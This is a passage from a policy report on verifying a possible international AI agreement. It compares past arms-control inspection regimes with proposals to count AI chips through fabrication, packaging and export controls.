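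However, inspectors have to know where to take samples. Baker finds that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for locating secret plants and depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Many states have not adopted the protocol, and even where it applies, the agency can be slow to reach a conclusion. In 2021 it was still assessing whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

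The states with nuclear weapons accept much less. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, an article in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*, reports the IAEA's conclusions for that year. For the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, the agency vouched only for material in selected facilities, which it chooses from lists that those states provide. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are therefore among the countries with the lightest nuclear inspection obligations, so the safeguards record is weak evidence of what either would accept for its data centres.

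### Chemical plants and their declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover a far larger civilian industry. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, and sorts the most worrying ones into three lists called schedules.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, such as sulphur mustard and nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and it must declare any site that makes over 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, including ingredients of nerve agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

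States also have to declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, says such plants could easily be misused to make chemical weapons. The duty to declare depends on a plant's equipment rather than its product, so a company cannot avoid it just by making an unlisted chemical.

Declarations cover the past year and the year ahead. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 chemicals, and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. OPCW inspectors then visit some sites to compare what they find with the state's declarations. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection, according to DESNZ, the British ministry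 responsible.

The OPCW inspects many industrial facilities, but each one infrequently. OPCW (2011) announced its 2,000th industry inspection in April of that year, when it had visited more than 1,500 facilities in over 80 countries. That is an average of about 1.3 visits per inspected facility in fourteen years. OPCW (2015) reported the 3,000th inspection and said the four inspections just completed had found the sites in compliance. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, records that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024.

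These results are reassuring about declared plants, but they have the same limit as the clean accounts in Iraq. A government that wanted to make nerve agent would have good reason to avoid the sites on the inspectors' list. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over a stockpile. AlchemPro's *OPCW addresses chemical weapons concerns in Syria* (2024) reports that eleven years later, the head of the OPCW told its member states that Syria had still not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. The convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any suspect site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

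### Inspectors at the missile factory gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate and ban all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. To check that production had stopped, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories.

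The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow whose plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets went to a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes this arrangement, called portal monitoring. Up to 30 inspectors per side could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter for as long as 13 years, but they could not enter the plant.

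Votkinsk was a difficult case because it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 and the banned SS-20 had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway cars, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore weighed and measured any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile, and an X-ray machine called CargoScan was to produce an image of what was inside. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. If the plant shipped 100 missiles a year (an invented figure), inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have an 8 per cent chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, and a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one if there were ten.

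The gate was a good place to watch because a missile is too big to carry out unnoticed. At Magna, Soviet inspectors examined any vehicle carrying a missile stage, as well as declared cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They could ignore nearly everything else, so the plant's other work stayed secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that neither country had ever before agreed to put its arms plants under inspection around the clock, and that whatever one side did at Votkinsk affected what the other could do at Magna.

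The worst known quarrel came in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed over whether the CargoScan equipment was ready, just as a missile was due to leave Votkinsk. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls this a rare low point in an otherwise cooperative arrangement.

Portal monitoring could show that no SS-20 had left through a particular gate, but not what other factories were making. Long after inspectors had left Votkinsk, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty, which ended in August 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, mostly because of satellites, radar and similar national means. Negotiators dropped portal monitoring from New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

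### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system to verify the ban. Many governments considered this an acceptable risk at the time. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, Western officials tended to doubt the military value of such weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory.

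Adding verification later proved hard, partly because of the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast a missile silo with a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. The silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious purpose. The fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

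Material accountancy is also little help with biological weapons because microbes, unlike plutonium, multiply. A state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and grow another from a vial. No biological equivalent of the significant quantity, which is eight kilograms for plutonium, would therefore give inspectors enough warning.

After signing the BWC, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The best information came from Vladimir Pasechnik,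 a former head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Size alone does not make production verifiable. Biopreparat's sites were large, yet foreign governments could know that a plant existed and still be wrong about its purpose.

UN inspectors in Iraq had a similar experience in the early 1990s, despite having far stronger powers than any treaty would have given them. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, and repeated visits did not prove otherwise. The best evidence came from suppliers' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. This was far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. So physical monitoring of biology can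 work when it follows orders for materials, and screening DNA orders applies the same principle.

Negotiators began work on a verification protocol for the BWC in 1995. Their draft would have required declarations of relevant sites, visits to those sites, and investigations when a member suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the measures would not reliably catch cheats but would put commercial secrets and research on biological defence at risk. Both objections can hold, because inspectors would have to see so much of a site to be confident about weapons that they would also see how a company makes its vaccines. Politics mattered too. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biological defence and export controls among the causes of failure, and other governments might have accepted a protocol that the United States would not.

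The talks never recovered. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that any future attempt to make the convention effective will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals, but they think an early breakthrough is unlikely.

### Controls on suppliers

Governments have also tried to stop dangerous goods from reaching the wrong buyers. Four groups of exporting countries have coordinated most of this work:

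| Regime | Active | Main goods covered | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced technology, including computers, bound for communist states | Members could veto one another's exceptions |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since the mid-1970s | Nuclear material, reactors and enrichment equipment, plus related dual-use goods | Voluntary guidelines, which tie nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards |
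| Australia Group | Since 1985 | Ingredients of chemical weapons, pathogens, fermenters and similar equipment | Common lists, which each member enforces through its own law |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including chip-making equipment | Common lists and exchange of information, with no veto over sales |

These regimes mainly restrict trade. None has inspectors who follow the goods after delivery, and each depends on national officials to license exports and investigate smuggling. A buyer can lie about how it will use the goods, route an order through another country, or find a supplier outside the group. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western firms, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded in 1992 by adding a separate list of dual-use goods.

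Trade records can still expose a lie. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. According to Baker, this inconsistency shows that compulsory reporting can help even when the reports are false, because a state that has to give details must keep them all consistent. However, the mismatch did not reveal the site in time, since the IAEA reached its conclusion years after the bombing.

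### Baker's verdict on the strongest systems

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and chose the strongest widely used monitoring system for each. These were IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties on long-range weapons, and the global network of about 300 sensors that detects nuclear tests. Baker found no known major failure in any of them. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected them all. The sensor network, for example, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

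The finding is encouraging, but it rests on few cases, and Baker is careful about how much it proves. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret fuel-cycle plant while the Additional Protocol applied, so the protocol is nearly untested against the problem that prompted it. Iran is a partial exception, since inspectors found undeclared activities there but could not establish all the details. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have attempted the worst violation of their treaties, which would have been to keep far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. The lack of attempts may mean that inspections deterred cheating, or that few parties wanted to cheat. The states most interested in a secret bomb may be the least willing to accept strong inspections.

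The record would also omit any secret programs that were never exposed. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because a state that wants its bomb to deter others has a reason to reveal it, and new governments sometimes expose what earlier ones hid. But this reasoning applies better to weapons than to a secret AI system, whose owner might gain more by using it secretly than by revealing it.

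### Which properties made the difference

Four properties come up repeatedly in these cases: scarce material, distinctive signs, large plants and a small share of legitimate use.

| | Scarce material | Distinctive signs | Large plants | Small legitimate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Radiation and stray particles | Usually | Yes for weapon-grade material, no for reactor fuel |
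| INF missiles | Not the main constraint | Size and shape | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Only some ingredients | Some, given a sample | For military quantities | Only for Schedule 1 |
| Biological weapons | No | Few | Not necessarily | No |

Distinctive signs seem to matter most. Biopreparat had large plants and still fooled people, whereas a few particles on a cloth can give inspectors reason to question past work in a disused room. It also helps if little of the production is legitimate, because inspectors then have less innocent activity to rule out, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this is not essential. Under it, governments inspected a huge civilian industry by setting thresholds, listing chemicals and accepting that most plants would rarely be inspected. Scarcity and size mainly help inspectors find places to inspect.

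Iraq had to obtain scarce material and build large plants that left distinctive signs, yet its program still went undetected. The properties in the table make verification possible, but inspectors also need the right to visit sites and some idea of where to look. The table compares only four technologies, and politics affected each of them, so it can't show how much each property contributes.

AI chips are scarce as long as few companies can make them, and a large cluster is a large facility. But nearly all uses of the chips are legitimate, and a cluster training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model. Daley therefore places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing without learning a company's or an army's secrets, and Daley considers it unproven that any system could do this against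 a determined state.

Daley also expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to limit access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Something similar happened in the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from a calculation of how many would be enough. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

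Baker is more hopeful about AI, on two conditions. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. Nuclear inspectors started with research reactors before they covered whole countries, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But the old safeguards agreements were hard to expand. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Model Additional Protocol, and each state then had to decide whether to adopt it.

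## Counting AI chips at the factory

Nuclear inspectors do most of their counting where material enters, leaves or changes form. An AI chip passes through several similar points between its design and its installation in a data centre. Different companies run these points, so an inspector could check one company's records against another's.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs most AI chips. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design their own with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have other companies manufacture their processors. A design is a computer file, so there is little to count at this stage except the masks, the patterned plates from which a factory prints the chip. Each design needs its own set of masks, so a list of the sets in a factory shows which chips it is ready to make.

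Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto it layer by layer, and other machines etch and coat it in between. The finest layers need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. An inspector could count these machines, each roughly the size of a bus, and the wafers that go in and out. Nearly all AI chip fabrication happens at TSMC in Taiwan. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

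But those plants mostly make other chips. The *Methodology* that the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate chip production puts the four designers' share of TSMC's most advanced wafer capacity in 2025 at about 10 per cent. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. A simple wafer count would therefore mostly reflect processors for phones and laptops.

A finished wafer carries dozens of identical rectangles called dies, each of which may become a processor. The fab tests every die, records which ones work and sends the wafer to be cut. Testing is the first step at which an inspector could count individual processors. Once the wafer is cut, the working and defective dies are no longer together in known positions.

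The processor also needs very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and inspectors could count the stacks that leave these three companies. TSMC then mounts the processor and its stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them. This step is called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. During these stages, inspectors could count the processors and stacks that go in, the packages that come out and the ones that fail.

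AI chips are much easier to pick out at the memory and packaging stages than at the fab. The four designers used about 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives slightly higher shares, and puts their share of processor wafers at 12 per cent. A count of HBM stacks would miss a chip designed to work without HBM, but such a chip would usually be slower.

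In the last stage, manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the packages on circuit boards and build them into servers. An inspector could count the servers and read a number from every chip inside. More firms work at this stage than at the earlier ones, so it is better suited to checking a count than to starting one.

The inspection work would grow quickly. TrendForce reports from TSMC's 2026 technology symposium that the company expects its CoWoS capacity to rise by more than 80 per cent a year between 2022 and 2027, or about nineteenfold in five years. But TSMC would still own most of the capacity, and inspectors could learn its procedures once and apply them at each new building.

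### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the MIRI draft would subject the whole chip supply chain to inspection. A technical body set up under the agreement would track every new AI chip from fabrication until someone installs it in a declared data centre. The article covers memory and processor manufacturing, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as key inputs. The draft suggests EUV machines as one input to start with.

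If inspectors cannot track production at a factory, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. This rule puts the burden of proof on the factory. A state that stalls inspectors would lose output, whereas in most arms control it would gain time. The rule also gives inspectors considerable power, so a government could accuse them of declaring tracking inadequate simply to shut a rival's factories. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written, and much of any such dispute would be about the annex.

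Compliance with a shutdown should be fairly easy to check from outside the fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity readings, since an idle fab draws far less power than a working one. For factories that stay open, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and audits of stock. It rates this approach as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. Most other proposals for monitoring hardware would take far longer.

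Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but would need the consensus of the agreement's governing council to sell chip-making equipment. The rule for equipment is stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. It is meant to guard against a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws. For the same reason, the council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

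An inspector also has to recognise an AI chip. The drafters admit that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does, which makes the job more complicated than measuring missile canisters at Votkinsk. Elsewhere they say AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Both can be true if the inspector can see the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors review designs and then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory followed the designs.

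### Illustration: one month at a chip plant

Epoch AI calculates how many wafers a batch of chips must have used. Turned round, its formula gives the number of chips to expect:

chips = *W* × *D* × *y* × *q*,

where *W* is the number of wafers, *D* the number of dies on each, *y* the share of dies that work (the yield) and *q* the share that survive packaging.

The die in an H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to almost 87 such dies, but a standard approximation subtracts a little over 23 for those cut off by the wafer's edge, which leaves about 63. A plant that finishes 1,000 of these wafers a month would therefore make about 63,000 dies. If 70 per cent of the dies work and, for now, packaging is assumed never to fail, the plant would get about 44,000 chips a month.

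Now suppose that the manager reports a yield of 68 per cent:

| | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dies made | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Working dies | 44,100 | 42,840 |
| Rejected dies | 18,900 | 20,160 |

The manager can now remove 1,260 working processors every month without creating a discrepancy in the records. If the manager can also get them packaged, one month's worth could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about 23 days, under the earlier assumptions about an H100's speed and 40 per cent use. Real production is far larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used very roughly 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. If all of them carried dies this size, a two-point error would hide nearly 38,000 processors a month.

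A reported yield of 68 per cent would not look suspicious. Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 per cent as typical for advanced processes, with large dies at the lower end, and yields usually improve as engineers gain experience with a process. An inspector who knew only this range would expect anything from 31,500 to 53,550 working dies from the plant. Counting wafers therefore puts an upper limit on production, but the range of plausible yields is far too wide for the count to reveal a theft.

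The remedy is to count the rejected dies as well. The plant claims 20,160 but has only 18,900, and because dies can be counted exactly, measurement error can't explain the missing 1,260. The manager could replace them with dummies, but one in sixteen dies in the bin would then be fake, and an inspector who tested 36 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one. The MIRI draft has a suitable rule for the chips it covers. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

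The memory makers' records provide a second check. If each chip takes six HBM stacks (another assumption), the 1,260 stolen processors need 7,560 stacks to be of much use. The thief would have to falsify a memory company's records as well as the fab's, or find stacks missing from both. Inspectors would also have to count failed packages, which are one possible source of such stacks because a plant that spoils a package discards the processor and the memory together. Epoch AI puts the success rate of the more mature type of CoWoS at 95 to 99 per cent. On 44,100 processors, the difference between those rates is 1,764 chips and 10,584 stacks a month, more than the false yield figure would hide.

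Inspectors would also have to count unfinished and unsold goods. Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the chip, so the example plant would have about 100,000 working dies between those two stages at any time. Finished chips can sit in storage much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. An inspector who compared production with sales alone would find a large gap at almost any factory, though nearly all of it would be legitimate inventory.

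This accounting requires the factory's own records, because public data can show how big the industry is but can't reveal missing chips. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices and gets 244,000 wafers of the 3-nanometre type for the first quarter of 2025. Another research firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated 215,000. The estimates are close for work done without access to the factory, but they differ by 29,000 wafers, enough for almost 1.3 million working dies of the size in the example.

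### Identifiers burned into the silicon

Counting chips is more reliable if each one has a unique identifier. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya describes the electronic chip ID, which fabs commonly burn into each die during the wafer test. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. In the example, inspectors would therefore expect 63 identifiers from each wafer, and they could check that each die was sold, rejected or still in stock instead of only comparing totals.

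The tester writes the identifier by blowing tiny fuses in the chip, which cannot be restored. An inspector can read it without opening the chip's package by connecting a standard adapter to four or five pins on the circuit board. Someone who wants to disguise a chip can corrupt the number by blowing more fuses. Changing it to a chosen number would require opening the package, rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam and resealing the package, and a laboratory could probably find traces of the work. Such a change might be worth the effort for one chip, but is unlikely to be for thousands.

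The weak point is the list of identifiers. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. nacicankaya argues that an insider who can do that might also be able to delete records of chips that smugglers want forgotten. The proposed remedy is a public commitment, which uses the hashes described earlier:

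1. TSMC computes a hash of each chip's identifier.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains.
3. It publishes the root and keeps everything else private.

Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, and web browsers already rely on one to check the certificates of websites. If anyone later removed or altered an identifier, the list would produce a different root. To prove that a chip was on the list, TSMC would only have to reveal the chip's identifier and one hash from each level of the tree below the root, or 16 hashes for a month's output of 44,100 chips. The scheme would cost almost nothing, and the root alone doesn't reveal the identifiers or how many there are.

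However, a commitment protects a list only from later changes. If someone had already left chips off, the published root would preserve the omission. nacicankaya finds this far-fetched, since someone would have had to plan secret chips before governments wanted any and then keep the plan from whistleblowers. That is a fair reply for chips TSMC has already made, but a much weaker one for chips made under a future treaty, when a government would have an obvious motive to keep some off the list. For those chips, only inspectors at the wafer test could show that the list is complete. The proposal also relies on the plausible inference that TSMC has kept such records. Finally, nacicankaya hopes that neither Washington nor Beijing would need to trust the other, but this assumes that Beijing would accept a Taiwanese company's records.

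### An existing rule at the fab

A complete list shows which chips exist, but the fab also has to know who it is making them for. In a letter to export officials, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China complained about fabs that send unpackaged dies to unvetted chip designers. He claimed that such exports had let Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtain millions of dies, all of which TSMC may well have counted correctly.

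The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already requires fabs, and companies that package and test chips, to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. For example, a trusted designer can vouch for the chip, or the fab can package the chip itself, outside China, and attest to facts about the finished product, such as that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

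The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the rule also requires some designers to give the fab details about their customers, which the fab must pass on to the government. These reports are quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes direct oversight of designers and packaging companies as one of the rule's two main purposes.

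It was unclear for a time whether the rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a separate rule on AI exports, and the chairman's letter asked it to confirm that this rule remained in effect. In April 2026 the bureau extended one of the rule's deadlines to the end of the year, which suggests that officials still regard it as law. The rule relies on companies' statements, with no inspections, which makes it closer to the chemical industry's declarations than to Article VI.

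### Could anyone build a secret fab?

All of this counting misses chips from a factory that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because such a factory is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain so in the coming years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that secretly building a whole supply chain would be very difficult, and that rewards for whistleblowers might be enough to expose an attempt.

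Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect this to last indefinitely. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, older and slower chips will eventually be enough, and these come from simpler factories that are easier to hide. Even then, they argue, a factory would be bigger and more conspicuous than the data centre that used its chips, so inspectors would lose track of hidden data centres before hidden factories. They add that tracking chip-making machines as well as chips would delay the problem.

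The comparison of sizes seems right, but a hidden fab would do more lasting damage because it could supply new chips every month, while a hidden data centre contains a fixed number. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If even one fab were secret, they would have to keep searching indefinitely.

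*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread to more factories. It also mentions that someone might develop a way to make chips without a giant factory. This looks unlikely soon, because new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature.

### China's own supply chain

The more immediate challenge is China's known chip industry, which already makes some AI chips. The MIRI drafters mention this as a caveat to their claim that the supply chain is narrow. ASML is barred from selling EUV machines to China, so Chinese fabs rely on the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV machines print coarser patterns, but a fab can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, at a higher cost and usually with a lower yield.

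China has begun to make its own version of the better DUV machines, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, sees the possible start of a second semiconductor supply chain. China's lithography output is still small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts it at five machines a year, against 130 from ASML.

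China is further from producing its own EUV machines. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation into a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, where a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and contains parts from older machines, some of them bought at auction. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for making one is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

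In a second, more public Chinese effort, the company Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026. According to a Russian news article, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), one of the company's smaller models produces just over 15 watts and can run for more than 100 hours. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods. Staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years, and the light source is only one of the main parts of a lithography machine.

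In the Shenzhen project, the Chinese government built a prototype of one of the most complicated machines in the world without announcing it. In 2025 the head of ASML was still saying that China would need "many, many years" to get that far, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known more than ASML. But the secret came out because people talked, as the whistleblower argument predicts. A prototype is also much easier to hide than production, because a fab needs several of these machines, equipment for all the other steps, and a large staff. The project doesn't show that China could run an advanced fab in secret, but it is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of how long foreign machines will remain necessary.

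A second supply chain in China would weaken restrictions on chips more than it would hinder counting them. Inspectors could count chips there much as they would in Taiwan if Beijing let them in, and they would have only a few more sites to visit if a few large companies did most of the work. The United States and its allies can slow China's AI industry as long as it needs foreign machines and memory, and they could use that dependence in negotiations. Once China can supply itself, that leverage would disappear, and an agreement would need China's consent at every step.

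This may also happen before better monitoring tools are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines proposals to build monitoring into chips. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. On that timetable, a programme started in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. China's EUV targets fall earlier, even if they slip by a year or two. Ansari concludes that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes such controls practical is shrinking. Factory counts look better by comparison because they don't need a new kind of chip.

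### Trade secrets on the factory floor

Chip makers have as much to hide as software companies do. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and memory makers don't consistently report how much HBM they sell. The theft case in Taiwan suggests how much outsiders want to know about TSMC's processes. Letting an inspector from a rival country walk freely around a factory and take notes would be a serious commercial risk. If physical inspection required that much access, it would lose much of its supposed advantage over software audits.

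One reply is that inspectors can count chips without seeing the most valuable secrets, which are mostly the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings that make a process work. They need to know only what enters and leaves each stage, and the INF inspectors at Magna showed that people can watch a gate without learning what goes on behind it. But anyone who knows how many dies a fab made and how many it rejected can work out the yield, which is also a closely guarded number.

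*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) proposes independent verification authorities and ways of sharing data that keep the underlying records private. Such an authority could see the yield and tell governments only whether the records add up. Finding one that the US government, the Chinese government and TSMC would all trust is a political problem, and there is no obvious candidate.

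Ilhan and colleagues focus mainly on whether a chip is what its maker claims, rather than on how many chips there are. Someone could tamper with a chip at any stage from design to manufacture, for instance by adding a hidden circuit. Ilhan and colleagues find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. These checks would matter a great deal if governments came to rely on monitoring features inside the chips. They also require far more access than counting does, because a verifier has to compare the chip with its design, which is where the objection about trade secrets is strongest.

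Chip companies also have their own reasons to want better records. The industry association SEMI has argued for traceability as a defence against tampering. Traceability would let a customer follow a device through every step of its manufacture, with cryptographic links between the steps. A fab that kept such records to reassure its customers would already have most of what a treaty inspector needs. It would still have to agree to share them, but it could do so without revealing how it makes the chips. A software company under audit may have to give auditors access to the model itself.

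## How well export controls track chips after sale

American export law is the nearest thing to a working system for tracking AI hardware, since no treaty inspectors follow chips after they leave the factory. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best chips out of China while selling them almost everywhere else. To do that, it has to know where chips go after companies buy them, often abroad and sometimes after several resales. The results have been poor, and the difficulty of tracking chips is only part of the reason.

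### What counts as a controlled chip

The rules define a controlled chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The strictest category includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also includes any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. This second test is meant to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones.

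The definition has changed because companies design chips to fit it. The 2022 rule also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the government replaced that test with the one for density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores just under 2,400 but has a lot of fast memory, so it is good at running finished models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A count of controlled chips alone would have missed all of these H20s, which together had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

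The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says it wants to limit China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them, so the rules also cover chipmaking machines. Since December 2024 they have covered high-bandwidth memory too, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. The US claims authority over many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology, and the rules still apply to those chips once they are part of a foreign server.

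### Licences and checks after delivery

Exporters must apply for a licence to send controlled chips to a restricted destination, and must say who will use the chips and for what. Officials can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. In November 2025 they let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, buy up to 35,000 chips each from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's generation. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

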